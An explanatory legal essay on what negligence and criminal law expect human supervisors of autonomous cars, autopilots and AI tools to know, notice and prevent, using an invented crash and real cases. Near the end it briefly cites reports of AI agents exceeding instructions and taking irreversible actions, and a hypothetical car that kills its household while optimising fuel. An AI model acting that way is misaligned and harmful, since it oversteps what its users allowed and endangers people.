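# What Human Supervisors of Autonomous Systems Are Legally Expected to Know, Foresee and Prevent

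## What the law asks about a human supervisor

The job of a human supervisor of an autonomous system is to watch it and step in when it fails. Some supervisors sit inside the machine, like the driver of a car that steers itself on the motorway. Others monitor an aircraft or ship from a desk many kilometres away, or oversee software that decides on loan applications or carries out a task on its own. When the system injures somebody, a court may have to decide whether the supervisor is to blame. Courts mostly apply the law of negligence, which is much older than these systems.

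The example from here on is an invented accident. Marta is travelling home at 90 km/h on a straight main road. She has switched on a system that steers, accelerates and brakes her car. She has read the owner's manual, which contains a warning that the system may fail to brake for stationary vehicles and that the driver must watch the road at all times. A van has broken down in her lane, and its driver, Paul, is standing behind it. The van is visible from 200 metres away, or eight seconds at Marta's speed. She spends those eight seconds looking for a song on the car's central screen. The car does not brake, and Paul dies in the collision.

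### Negligence

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), a civil jury instruction, people are negligent if they do something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something such a person would do. Failing to act is the important part for supervisors. Marta's fault, if she has one, is that she did not intervene.

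To win compensation from Marta, Paul's family must prove every element of a negligence claim. The first is that she owed Paul a duty of care, which is rarely disputed on the road. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), drivers must use reasonable care and keep a lookout for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles.

She must also have breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces the main factors listed in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions against it. These seem easy to weigh in Marta's case, because vehicles do break down on main roads, a collision at 90 km/h can easily kill, and looking up from a screen is no burden. Watching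 the road for every moment of a two-hour drive is a greater burden, and much of the argument about supervisors concerns how to weigh it.

The law also requires causation. The usual "but for" test is whether Paul would have lived if Marta had been watching. If he would have died anyway, her carelessness, however serious, did not cause his death.

Finally, the harm must be of a kind that a reasonable person in Marta's position would have foreseen as a real possibility, though she need not have foreseen this particular van or man. American law has shifted on where foreseeability belongs among the elements. As the law professor Steenson (2023) explains, the Third Restatement, which the institute adopted in 2010, removes foreseeability from the question of duty and makes it a factor in breach. It also replaces the old term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability", meaning roughly whether the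 harm came from the same risks that made the conduct careless. Judges usually decide whether a duty exists, while juries usually decide whether the defendant breached it, so under the Restatement a jury would usually decide whether Marta should have expected her car to miss a parked van.

### When carelessness is a crime

The state may also prosecute Marta. A prosecutor would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Paul's family generally has to show only that their account is more likely true than not. In many places, a conviction also requires more serious carelessness than the family's claim does.

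The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 592. Gross Vehicular Manslaughter (Pen. Code, § 192(c)(1))* (2025) requires gross negligence, which is "more than ordinary carelessness, inattention, or mistake in judgment". It means that the driver acted in a reckless way that created a high risk of death or great bodily injury, and that a reasonable person would have known of that risk. Under the same instruction, a death can have several causes as long as the driver's conduct was a substantial factor, so the failure of the car's own braking would not by itself clear Marta.

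Other American definitions depend on the defendant's state of mind. New York's penal law, as excerpted on the law-teaching site Open Casebook, defines criminal negligence as a failure to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk that grossly deviates from reasonable care. Recklessness is more serious, and under the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures that Open Casebook also reproduces, it means being aware of the risk and consciously disregarding it. Marta was closer to reckless if she thought about parked vehicles and decided to chance it, and at most negligent if the danger never crossed her mind. Open Casebook notes that punishing people for what they should have been aware of can be unjust, which is why the Model Penal Code and many jurisdictions require more for criminal liability than the carelessness that would support a civil claim.

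The case closest to a supervisor's typical failing, the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Beatty* (2008), involved no automation. A driver's vehicle crossed the centre line for no apparent reason and hit an oncoming car, killing all three people in it. To convict him of dangerous driving, the court required a "marked departure" from the care of a reasonable person. According to *Beatty, J.F., and the Law of Manslaughter*, a momentary lapse of attention was enough for civil negligence but not for that crime. BC Injury Law's *Supreme Court of Canada Clarifies Law of Dangerous Driving* quotes the Chief Justice's reasoning that even good drivers have such lapses, which may lead to civil liability or a conviction for the lesser offence of careless driving, but generally not for dangerous driving. In *R. v. Roy* (2012), the court described the line between civil and criminal fault as a matter of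 degree, and required the trial court to identify how the driver's departure was a marked one.

Spending eight seconds on a music menu is somewhere near that line, and two juries might well disagree about it. Watching a film for half an hour would be much harder to defend.

Some legal systems do not require gross carelessness for criminal liability. In California, killing someone through ordinary negligence while driving is a lesser crime, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 593. Misdemeanor Vehicular Manslaughter (Pen. Code, § 192(c)(2))* (2025). Gless and Ligeti (2024), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, explain that under German law and in many other civil law systems, a person is criminally negligent if the harm is attributable to them, they could have foreseen it, and they failed to take the care necessary to avert it. This is close to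 the civil test that Paul's family would have to meet.

### Two ways of being informed

Both kinds of case depend heavily on what the supervisor knew. This can mean knowledge of the system's limits, learned beforehand from a manual, a training course or experience. It can also mean situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what the machine and its surroundings are doing and what is likely to happen next.

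A supervisor can have either without the other. Marta knew that her car might not brake for a parked vehicle, but she did not know that one was in front of her. Suppose instead that her brother Jan had borrowed the car, and that nobody had told him about this weakness. Jan watches the road closely. He sees the van from 200 metres away and waits for the car to slow down, as it has for every moving vehicle that evening. By the time he realises that it won't, he is too close to stop, and Paul still dies.

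The law also distinguishes actual knowledge from constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge is what a person in fact knew. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because a reasonable person would have known it or found it out. A California jury instruction for train operators, available as Forms Workflow's *804. Lookout for Crossing Traffic*, covers both by requiring an operator who "discovers, or should have discovered" a person on or near the track to use reasonable care to avoid harm. Without constructive knowledge, an operator who never looked at the track would be harder to hold liable than one who did.

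| | Actual knowledge | Constructive knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The system's limits | Marta has read the warning about stationary vehicles. | Jan has not read it, but a court might find that a careful borrower would have read it or asked. |
| The present situation | Jan sees the van. | Marta does not see the van, but a driver who was watching the road would have. |

### Three questions for the court

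For a supervisor, the elements of negligence reduce to three questions: what this person should have known about the system, what they should have noticed at the time, and what they could have done before it was too late. The first two mainly concern breach, and the third mainly concerns causation.

Marta does badly on all three. She knew of the weakness, and any driver with her eyes on the road would have noticed the van. She also had time to stop. If an attentive driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) covers 37.5 metres during the reaction and about 45 metres under braking. That is roughly 82 metres in total, and Marta had 200. Jan, by contrast, noticed the van in good time, so the dispute about him would be over what he should have known about the car.

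If the van were instead on the far side of a crest and came into view only 50 metres ahead, even a perfectly attentive driver would hit it at about 76 km/h, on the same assumptions. Marta would be just as careless as before, but Paul's family would struggle to show that her carelessness caused his death.

A supervisor who was paying attention but made a poor choice gets some allowance. Under the California manslaughter instruction, a person who faces a sudden emergency that their own negligence did not cause needs only to use the care and judgement of an ordinarily careful person in that situation, even if another course later turns out to have been safer. An alert driver who swerved the wrong way could rely on this rule, but Marta probably could not, since the emergency was sudden only because she was looking elsewhere.

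The three questions also apply to decisions made before the final seconds. A driver who switches the system on in thick fog, knowing it cannot cope with fog, may have been negligent in doing so, even if no human could have prevented the collision once the van appeared.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

What a person should have noticed depends on whether they were supposed to be watching. For road vehicles, engineers describe this using the levels from 0 to 5 in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (standard J3016, 2021). The levels differ in who steers and controls speed, who detects and responds to objects and events, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

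In a Level 2 car such as Marta's, the system steers and controls speed. The driver must watch the road, supervise the system, judge whether it is appropriate to use, and take over immediately whenever necessary.

At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. The human does not have to supervise it, but must be ready to respond to a takeover request, the system's signal that a human has to resume control. The human must also react to an evident fault in the vehicle, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request. In a Level 3 car, Marta could have looked for her song, and the system would have had to handle the van or request a takeover early enough for her to respond.

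A Level 4 system does not need a human to take over within its design domain. If it fails or is about to leave that domain, it brings the vehicle to a safe condition by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder. The person inside is a passenger and may sleep.

These levels describe the maker's design and the role it gives the human, whatever the human actually does. A driver who stops monitoring still has the role of driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still supposed to respond. SAE International also insists that a prototype with a Level 4 design remains Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver has to supervise it and intervene when necessary. That test driver may have to watch as closely as Marta, although the Level 4 label suggests that nobody needs to.

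SAE International calls its automation levels "technical rather than legal", and lawmakers may choose whether to adopt them. The US Department of Transportation used them in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, as the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported. The European Union's Regulation 2019/2144 instead distinguishes an "automated vehicle", in which driver intervention is still expected or required, from a "fully automated vehicle", which moves without any driver supervision. Gless and Ligeti match these to Levels 3 and 4, but the match is inexact. By their account, EU rules require even a fully automated vehicle to request a human takeover when it reaches the limits of its operating conditions, whereas under SAE's definition nobody in a Level 4 car has to respond to such a request. A court will therefore need the statute and the facts, as well as the level, to determine what a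 particular supervisor had to do.

The hardest problem arises when the human must watch throughout, as Marta had to. If her car drifted out of its lane every few minutes, she would be kept busy and would probably catch most of its mistakes. But if it makes one serious mistake in several years, she has nothing to do for all that time and then must act within seconds. As a system improves, its supervisor has less to do and finds it harder to keep watching. Psychologists speak of vigilance decrement, the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they watch, and of automation complacency, the habit of checking a system less because it has usually worked. Yet Marta's duty at Level 2 stays the same when the car improves. A court will still compare her with a reasonably careful driver who was looking at the road, although it is an open question how many real drivers would be looking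 at the road after two uneventful years in that car.

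## The duty to keep a constant lookout

Motorists have argued since at least the 1960s that the car was driving, with little success, and Marta might try the same defence. In a 1949 case about an aircraft, an American judge had already stated the duty to keep watching a machine that steers itself.

### A collision under robot control

On the morning of 18 July 1947, a US Army "Black Widow" fighter collided with an Aeronca Cub, a small private plane, over Wauseon, Ohio, killing the Cub's owner, Walter Hyde, 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, 18. The fighter was flying at 220 mph (about 354 km/h) under "robot control", now called autopilot. The victims' families sued the federal government for negligence.

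The army pilot testified that he had kept a constant lookout and had looked in every direction every 15 seconds. But he had not seen the Cub, and he did not know he had hit another plane until he was back at his base. In *Brouse v. United States*, District Judge Freed (1949) ruled for the families. He held that those in charge of a plane under robot control have an "unavoidable" obligation to keep a "proper and constant lookout", and that this was particularly clear when the plane was crossing an established airway, as the fighter was.

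Looking out every 15 seconds may not be often enough to count as a constant lookout. At 220 mph, an aircraft covers about 0.92 of a mile (1.5 km) in that time, and if the Cub was flying towards the fighter, the gap between them shrank by even more. A pilot who kept strictly to his 15 seconds could have searched the sky, missed a small plane a mile away, and hit it before he searched again.

Freed did not do this calculation, and he never explained what was wrong with the pilot's lookout. He may not have believed that the pilot looked every 15 seconds. In that case the ruling is about a man who was hardly looking at all, and few people would disagree with it. Or he may have believed the pilot and thought that 15 seconds was too long, which would make the duty very strict. His remark that the fighter was "totally oblivious" to the danger suggests that he did not believe the pilot, but he did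 not say so.

Freed seems to have reasoned mostly backwards from the collision. The planes were at the same height, and nothing suggested that Hyde had done anything wrong, so the army pilot could not have been looking properly. Freed did not discuss which direction the Cub came from or how long it would have been visible. He addressed causation in one sentence, stating that a proper lookout would have prevented the collision. He also found that the fighter had broken civil aviation rules, but did not identify them.

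Courts had long drawn this kind of inference at sea. In an 1899 case, which Haight (1984) quotes in *Granholm v. TFL EXP*, the US Supreme Court said that a lookout's failure to see lights or vessels that "proper watchfulness" would have revealed is "conclusive evidence of a defective lookout" unless someone can explain it. This is reasonable when the object was in plain view for a long time, like Marta's van. It is harder on someone who missed something that many careful observers would also have missed. To tell the two situations apart, a court must ask what was visible and for how long.

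Other judges have been slightly more specific about what a proper lookout involves. In *Crouse v. United States* (1955), a road collision case, a federal court held that a proper lookout depends on the circumstances, and that a driver who is changing course must keep looking until all danger of a collision has passed. That gives a driver some idea of when to stop looking, but a supervisor on a long, uneventful journey never reaches that point.

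### Cruise control and speeding

Milton Packin was convicted in New Jersey of driving at 69 mph in a 50 mph zone. He testified that his cruise control had been repaired early that morning and that he had set it to 50. He did not look at the speedometer again until the car "took off". On appeal, he argued that he had not been "driving", because the device was controlling the speed, and that in any case he had meant to obey the limit.

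Labrecque (1969), in *State v. Packin*, rejected both arguments. A motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it, and is just as responsible if the device fails to do something the law requires of the motorist. Packin's good intentions did not matter. The court added that he could have disengaged the cruise control by touching the brake.

Police in Kansas caught Keith Baker driving 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. He offered evidence that his cruise control had jammed while accelerating, and that he had pressed the off and coast buttons and tapped the brakes, none of which worked immediately. The trial court refused to hear this evidence. In *State v. Baker*, Spencer (1977) upheld the conviction, for which the sentence was $10 and costs.

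Baker conceded that speeding was an "absolute liability" offence in Kansas, so the state did not have to prove he intended to speed, but he argued that it still had to prove a voluntary act. Spencer accepted that a driver would have a defence if the speeding resulted from something unforeseen that the driver neither caused nor could prevent. But he thought a faulty cruise control was different from a sudden failure of the brakes or throttle, because a car cannot run without those, whereas Baker had chosen to hand part of his job to an optional device. The Kansas legislature repealed the speeding statute in 1996, but the annotation in the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *8-1336* still summarises the ruling as "Defective cruise control no defense".

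The distinction is not entirely clear-cut. Spencer himself cited an Ohio case in which the state supreme court restored a bus driver's conviction for running a stop sign after his brakes failed without warning. The distinction also depends on the driver having a real choice about using the device. Drivers have that choice with cruise control and with Marta's system, but the distinction would be less convincing for automation that a driver cannot turn off.

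These cases are less useful for judging Marta than their language suggests, because speeding in both states was a strict liability offence. The prosecution only had to prove that the defendant drove above the limit, and whether the defendant took care was mostly irrelevant. In a negligence claim, care is the central question. If Baker's jammed cruise control had injured somebody who then sued him for negligence, his attempts to switch it off would have been central to his defence, and a jury might well have decided that he did everything a reasonable driver could. So a court could use the speeding cases to conclude that Marta was driving, but it would still have to decide whether she drove carelessly.

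In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the history of autopilots and cruise control and found that the legal focus stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work. They call this "counter-intuitive". For speeding, at least, it seems fairly easy to defend. The penalties are small, drivers can spot the problem by glancing at the speedometer, and a state that accepted faulty cruise control as an excuse would have to investigate the cruise control of everyone it stopped.

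### The first felony case over Autopilot

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine service driver in California, was using Autopilot, Tesla's partially automated driving system, in a Model S. According to Fortune (2023), the car left a freeway at 74 mph (119 km/h), ran a red light on a local street in Gardena and struck a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

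Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system. He initially pleaded not guilty, but in 2023 he pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting conviction without disputing the charges.

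The driver had faced more than seven years in prison. The judge instead gave him two years of probation, with a possible four years in prison if he broke its terms, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla driver sentenced to probation for deadly Autopilot crash*. Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* lists the other conditions, including 90 days of house arrest, 100 hours of community service and 31 days of work for the state transport department or another approved group.

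Experts quoted in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) saw the charges as a warning to drivers that they cannot rely on systems like Autopilot and may face prosecution if somebody dies. Alcazar Lopez's widow thought Riad's probation was too lenient, but she also blamed Tesla. A civil jury later divided responsibility between the driver and the company in another Autopilot case, *Benavides v. Tesla*.

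The case is a weak precedent because the plea meant that no jury had to decide how closely Riad should have been watching, or whether his reliance on Autopilot made his conduct less reckless. The prosecution of the test driver in the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, also ended in a plea. Both prosecutions show that using automation does not protect a driver from being charged, but neither led a court to define how much attention a driver owes.

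### The empty driver's seat

China's Supreme People's Court has gone further and issued a national rule. On 13 February 2026 it published five "guiding cases" on road safety crimes, which lower courts are to refer to when deciding similar cases. In one of them, No. 271, a man surnamed Wang switched on his car's assisted driving system after getting drunk. He had installed a device that imitated a hand's grip on the steering wheel, so that the car would not detect that nobody was holding it. He then moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep.

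The car drove on and eventually stopped near Wang's destination, where it blocked the road. According to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026), passers-by found him and called the police. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) describes the system as Level 2 and says there was no accident. The trial court convicted Wang of dangerous driving, fined him 4,000 yuan (about $580) and sentenced him to a month and 15 days of detention. He did not appeal. Evelyn's *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* (2026) identifies the main issue as whether he could be guilty of dangerous driving when he was not physically controlling the car.

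*辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!最高法首发指导性案例* (Wei, 2026) describes the general rule that an assisted driving system cannot replace the human as the driver. Someone who activates it is still the person performing the driving task and is responsible for safety. More narrowly, people who use a privately installed device to evade the system's monitoring are liable as drivers even if they are not in the driver's seat.

Wang's case settles who the driver is, but not how attentive the driver must be. Wang remained the driver after changing seats, and a sober person who stays behind the wheel has an even weaker argument for not being the driver. But Wang was drunk, asleep, in the wrong seat and cheating the monitoring system, so the court did not need to decide which of these would have been enough on its own. He was also guilty without having harmed anybody, so the court did not have to ask what an attentive driver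 would have seen or done. In this respect his case is closer to the American speeding cases than to Marta's.

Later Chinese convictions involve conduct only slightly closer to that of an ordinary driver. Huanqiu's *事发深夜,男子酒后开“智驾”回家醉倒红绿灯前* describes a man in Wuhan who set a Level 2 system to take him home at 40 to 50 km/h and fell asleep in the driver's seat. Five minutes later the car stopped at a red light, where it stayed until firefighters broke a window. His lawyers could not argue that the driver's seat was empty, but his blood alcohol was 212 mg per 100 ml. In a Jiangsu case reported by Internet Info Agency (2026), a drunk driver slept while his car travelled more than 100 km and then stopped in a motorway lane, causing a collision that injured people. The court convicted him and ordered him to pay compensation. Both cases are still very different from that of a sober driver who looks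 at a music menu for eight seconds.

The guiding case is also hard to reconcile with Level 3, where the human does not have to watch. China approved trial operations for two Level 3 models in December 2025, according to Caixin, and officials were revising the road traffic law to clarify liability for automated vehicles.

### Lookouts in the air and at sea

Pilots and ships' crews had autopilots long before motorists did, and their lookout rules make no exception for autopilot use. Under the US "see-and-avoid" rule, each person operating an aircraft must be vigilant enough to see and avoid other aircraft whenever the weather permits, including when flying by instruments. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires every vessel to maintain a proper lookout "at all times", by sight, hearing and all other available means that suit the circumstances.

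The wording of the aviation rule still matters in court. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. PBS's *U.S. government admits negligence in DC midair collision that killed 67 people* (2025) reports that the government later admitted liability, partly because of the Army pilots' "failure to maintain vigilance". Boyer (2025) notes that the filing admitting liability also faulted the airliner's pilots. The government was conceding much the same duty as in the case it lost in 1949, though this dispute was not about automation.

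The see-and-avoid rule applies to each person operating the aircraft, while Rule 5 applies to the vessel. This difference matters for supervisors. A ship can keep watch at all times, even though no member of its crew can, because people take turns, but Marta has nobody to relieve her. Haight describes it as well settled that a proper lookout must have no other duties, and a ship with a large enough crew can arrange that too.

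A recent English case shows how badly a watch can fail when one person is responsible for it. On 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong* sailed at 16 knots into the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored off the Humber with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. The explosion and fire killed Mark Pernia, a sailor at the *Solong*'s bow. A jury convicted the captain, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison (*R v Vladimir Motin*, Baker, 2026).

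Motin claimed that he had seen the tanker and had tried and failed to switch from autopilot to manual steering. In a separate ruling on the facts, Baker found it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout from about 10:00 until the collision just before 10:47, although the ship's radar had picked up the tanker at about 10:10. Like Freed, Baker inferred this partly from the collision itself, since a working ship does not normally hit a large anchored tanker at full speed if anyone on the bridge has seen it. He also relied on Motin's inaction for a full minute after the impact, what Motin told his chief engineer, messages from Motin's wife and the opinion of an expert mariner. Baker said that none of these points was proof on its own.

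Baker thought Motin would have been more culpable if his own story were true, because a captain who saw the tanker and neither stopped nor sounded the alarm would have been reckless with his crew's lives. But a supervisor who sees a hazard and doesn't act is not always more culpable than one who misses it. Jan saw the van and honestly expected the car to brake for it, and most people would probably blame him less than Marta.

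Motin had also routinely sailed without a bridge watch alarm, which checks whether the officer on watch is still responding. An international safety convention requires the alarm. Baker attributed this practice to "complacency and arrogance" and gave Motin less credit for his good record as a result. He declined to speculate about whether the alarm would have prevented the collision. A court can judge a captain's decision to leave such an alarm off separately from the lapse that follows.

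The case that most directly concerns the limits of human attention involves a solo sailor who was asleep when a ship hit his yacht. In July 1981 Kai Granholm was sailing from Rhode Island to Portugal. On a clear night, with the yacht on autopilot, he scanned the horizon, saw no lights, set a timer for 30 minutes and went below to sleep. Before the timer rang, the container ship *TFL Express*, also on autopilot, hit the yacht from behind. The ship's lookout had failed to notice the yacht's light.

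Haight divided the fault equally. The ship's lights should have been visible from at least ten miles away, and at 18 knots the ship took 33 minutes to cover that distance. Granholm was therefore negligent, because he had either missed lights that were already visible when he went below or slept for longer than he thought, leaving the yacht without a lookout for all that time.

The judge acknowledged that it "may seem unfeeling" to condemn solo sailors for sleeping at night, but said they choose this dangerous hobby. He also thought Granholm should have rested by day, as he usually did, when other ships could see the yacht more easily. This is a little more lenient than "at all times", because a sailor who sleeps by day is not keeping a lookout either. A columnist in The Log, answering a reader's question about solo races, likewise accepts that nobody can watch 24 hours a day and says liability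 will depend on the facts.

None of these courts asked how long a person who is awake can keep watching. Vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during prolonged monitoring, is less obvious than a sailor's need for sleep. The courts left the duty with the person who had engaged the system or was in charge of it, however long it had been running without trouble. Whether that is fair to the supervisor is a separate question, and it depends on evidence these judges did not have. The experts at Motin's trial did raise the possibility of human error, but Baker noted that they were master mariners with no specific expertise in behavioural science.

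## What a supervisor should have known about the system

Jan, who borrowed Marta's car, was watching the road, so he would have satisfied most of the judges in the lookout cases. The case against him depends on what he should have known about the car.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that American courts focus on what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, and try to avoid hindsight bias. The court has to decide whether a reasonable person in Jan's position would have known when he set off that the car could miss a parked van, even though everybody knows it after the collision.

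### Manuals, warnings, training and experience

Marta had read her owner's manual. Even if she hadn't, a court could treat her as knowing what was in it, because a careful owner would find out when the system was likely to fail. This argument would be weaker if the warning were a single sentence on page 214. It is also weaker for Jan, who had the car for one evening, although he knew he had never used the system and could have asked Marta about it.

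The wording of a warning matters too. An instruction to watch the road would not have saved Paul, because Jan was already watching it. A driver who knows that the car may not brake for stationary vehicles has a reason to brake as soon as he sees one.

Warnings on a screen are harder to miss, but people get used to them. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) quotes Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely on software that alerts doctors to dangerous combinations of drugs. According to them, these systems have often issued so many alerts that doctors ignore them or switch them off, and the software records this. In court, that record would be strong evidence that a doctor received the relevant warning, but much weaker evidence that the doctor took it in if it looked just like hundreds of earlier, needless alerts.

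An operator who has been trained on a system's weaknesses can hardly deny knowing about them. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) recommends compulsory training and licences for people who use AI systems such as automated cars. This would make supervisors more competent and give courts a minimum level of knowledge to expect of them. With a related aim, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand those systems' limits.

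A supervisor's own experience can be the strongest evidence of what they should have known. If Jan had been at the wheel the week before when the car failed to brake for a parked lorry, he would have actual knowledge of the weakness, whatever the manual contained. People can also learn things from experience that are not in any manual. Selbst cites a study of an AI tool for detecting sepsis at Duke University's hospitals, in which Mark Sendak and colleagues found that medical staff developed new expertise and intuitions about the tool over time. A court could reasonably expect more of those staff than of a doctor in her first week, so experienced supervisors may be liable for missing a failure that a newcomer could miss without blame.

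Finally, courts expect professionals to know what is common knowledge in their trade, even if they have not read about it. Selbst describes how an industry's new intuitions about a technology can become best practices and customs, which then serve as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Private motorists have no trade, so a court would have to ask what ordinary drivers of such cars generally know.

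### A warning against two years of smooth driving

These sources of knowledge can contradict one another. Suppose Marta has driven her car for two years and approaches a stationary vehicle about once a week. The car has braked every time, but she has read that it might not. What does she now know about its braking?

Marta's two years without a failure are weaker evidence of the system's safety than she may think. If the system misses one stationary vehicle in every 1,000, a driver who meets 104 of them in two years has about a 90% chance of never seeing it fail. Even if it misses one in 100, which would make it extremely dangerous, about a third of drivers would see no failure in that time. The warning was about a rare event, so two years without a failure are roughly what Marta should have expected if the warning was accurate. A court can therefore find that a reasonable person would still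 have believed the warning.

People don't do this calculation at the wheel. They come to trust a machine they see working every week, and that experience can outweigh a warning they read once, two years ago. Advertising may also have encouraged that trust. The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, said he believed his car would warn him and brake if something was ahead. Such beliefs may be understandable and may be a reason to blame the manufacturer as well, but they do not cancel a specific warning that the driver has read.

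If a driver has seen the system perform worse than the manual describes, that experience should count for more than the manual. A driver who has twice seen the car fail to stop for a parked lorry cannot rely on the manual's statement that it will. Drivers are entitled to trust a manufacturer about things they can't check, but this driver has already seen the system fail.

Software updates complicate this further. Selbst points out that traditional machines are stable once they leave the factory, while makers often design AI systems to change their behaviour with new data. After a large update, Marta's two years of experience are partly with a different system. She might reasonably assume that an update makes the car safer, and she would usually be right. But if the manufacturer had told her that the update changed how the car brakes, she would have less excuse for relying on how the old version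 braked.

### The kind of harm, not the exact manner

Even a well-informed supervisor will rarely foresee exactly how a system will fail. Marta's car might have failed to detect the van because glare from the low sun obscured a camera's view, or because the software misclassified the van's white doors as sky. She could not have predicted either, but under negligence law it is generally enough that she could have foreseen harm of the same kind, such as a collision with a vehicle stopped in the road.

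*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two House of Lords decisions, among others, for this rule. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open and unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, the vapour exploded, and an eight-year-old boy was severely burned. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won. In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), a council left a rotten boat on its land. Two teenagers propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and the boat fell on one of them and paralysed him. The council was liable because it was foreseeable that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt.

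American courts have held injuries to be foreseeable even when they resulted from very odd chains of events. Abungu describes a case in which a collision sent a railway engine careering around a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger. In another, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed.

The rule also makes it possible to judge conduct separately from luck. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of foreseeable dangers. Likewise, a supervisor who ignores a screen for an hour is equally careless whether nothing happens or somebody dies.

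However, the rule does not define a "kind" of harm, and the parties will describe it however suits them. Paul's family would call it a collision with a stopped vehicle, while Marta's lawyers might call it a failure of this version of the software to recognise this van in this light. Abungu expects the same dispute in lawsuits over AI agents, and cites Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, who say it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries are unforeseeable.

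A thought experiment by the law professor Ryan Calo, which Selbst discusses, shows how hard it can be to foresee what a system will do. A hybrid car that is free to experiment with ways to save fuel learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery. It runs its petrol engine all night in the garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the household. The designers had expected crashes but not poisoning. Selbst treats this as a different category of harm, and as an unrealistic risk for a machine that only drives. But exhaust fumes in a closed garage are one of the best-known dangers of a petrol car, and a court might well decide that somebody should have foreseen them. Selbst's view is easier to accept for the car's owner, who would have no reason to expect the car to start its own engine at night.

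When Selbst wrote in 2020, every AI system on the market had a specified and limited purpose. The same AI agent can now carry out many different tasks, and it is much less clear what kinds of harm to expect. Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI* that an agent may cause harm in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. Blycha and colleagues point to public reports of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, and therefore place harm of that kind within what an organisation "knows or ought to know" when it deploys an agent. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and cannot be a defence.

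Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own system for controlling agents, and strict liability rules would make it more attractive. Their argument is still good against an organisation that has chosen to use an agent and has had time to look into its record, but it is weaker against an employee whose manager has told them to watch the agent.

Abungu argues that AI systems are opaque because their developers chose accuracy and efficiency over designs that people can understand, so courts should make it easier for injured people to prove foreseeability against developers. That reason does not apply to supervisors, who did not choose the design and may understand the system less than anyone else involved.

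### Can users foresee an AI system's errors?

Selbst's main argument is that users often cannot foresee an AI system's errors in a way that would help them act. The argument depends on a distinction between systems that imitate human abilities and systems meant to exceed them.

A self-driving car imitates a human ability. People know what a dog, a bus or a crosswalk looks like, so they can tell when the car has misidentified one. Selbst's argument doesn't help Marta much, since any driver could see that a car heading for a van at full speed was making a mistake.

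Many systems that advise doctors, investors or security staff are meant to find patterns that people can't see. Suppose such a system recommends an unusual treatment for a patient. If the doctor could reliably tell good recommendations from bad ones, she would not need the system. If the patient gets worse, she may still not know whether the recommendation was wrong, because he might have done even worse on another treatment. A wrong diagnosis usually does come to light, but often only through the harm it causes.

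Selbst concludes that the doctor has no principled basis for overruling the system. If it was reasonable to use the system, a court cannot call her unreasonable for missing an error that no human could detect. Doing so would impose strict liability. But if the court excuses her, the patient gets no compensation from her. Selbst fears that this could become the normal outcome, even if AI reduces the total number of injuries.

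Selbst admits that this does not fit neatly with the rule about kinds of harm. Everyone knows that a medical system can give bad advice that injures patients. The harm and the victims are the same as in any other malpractice case, and the law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how the harm will happen. He concedes that "AI will not actually challenge traditional notions of foreseeability", but thinks courts may in practice have to treat AI's errors as a new kind of unforeseeable harm.

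His argument is really about breach. Once the court has found that the harm was foreseeable, it still has to decide what a careful user would have done differently. It cannot use the rule about kinds of harm to decide this. If there was nothing the user could reasonably have done, she was not negligent.

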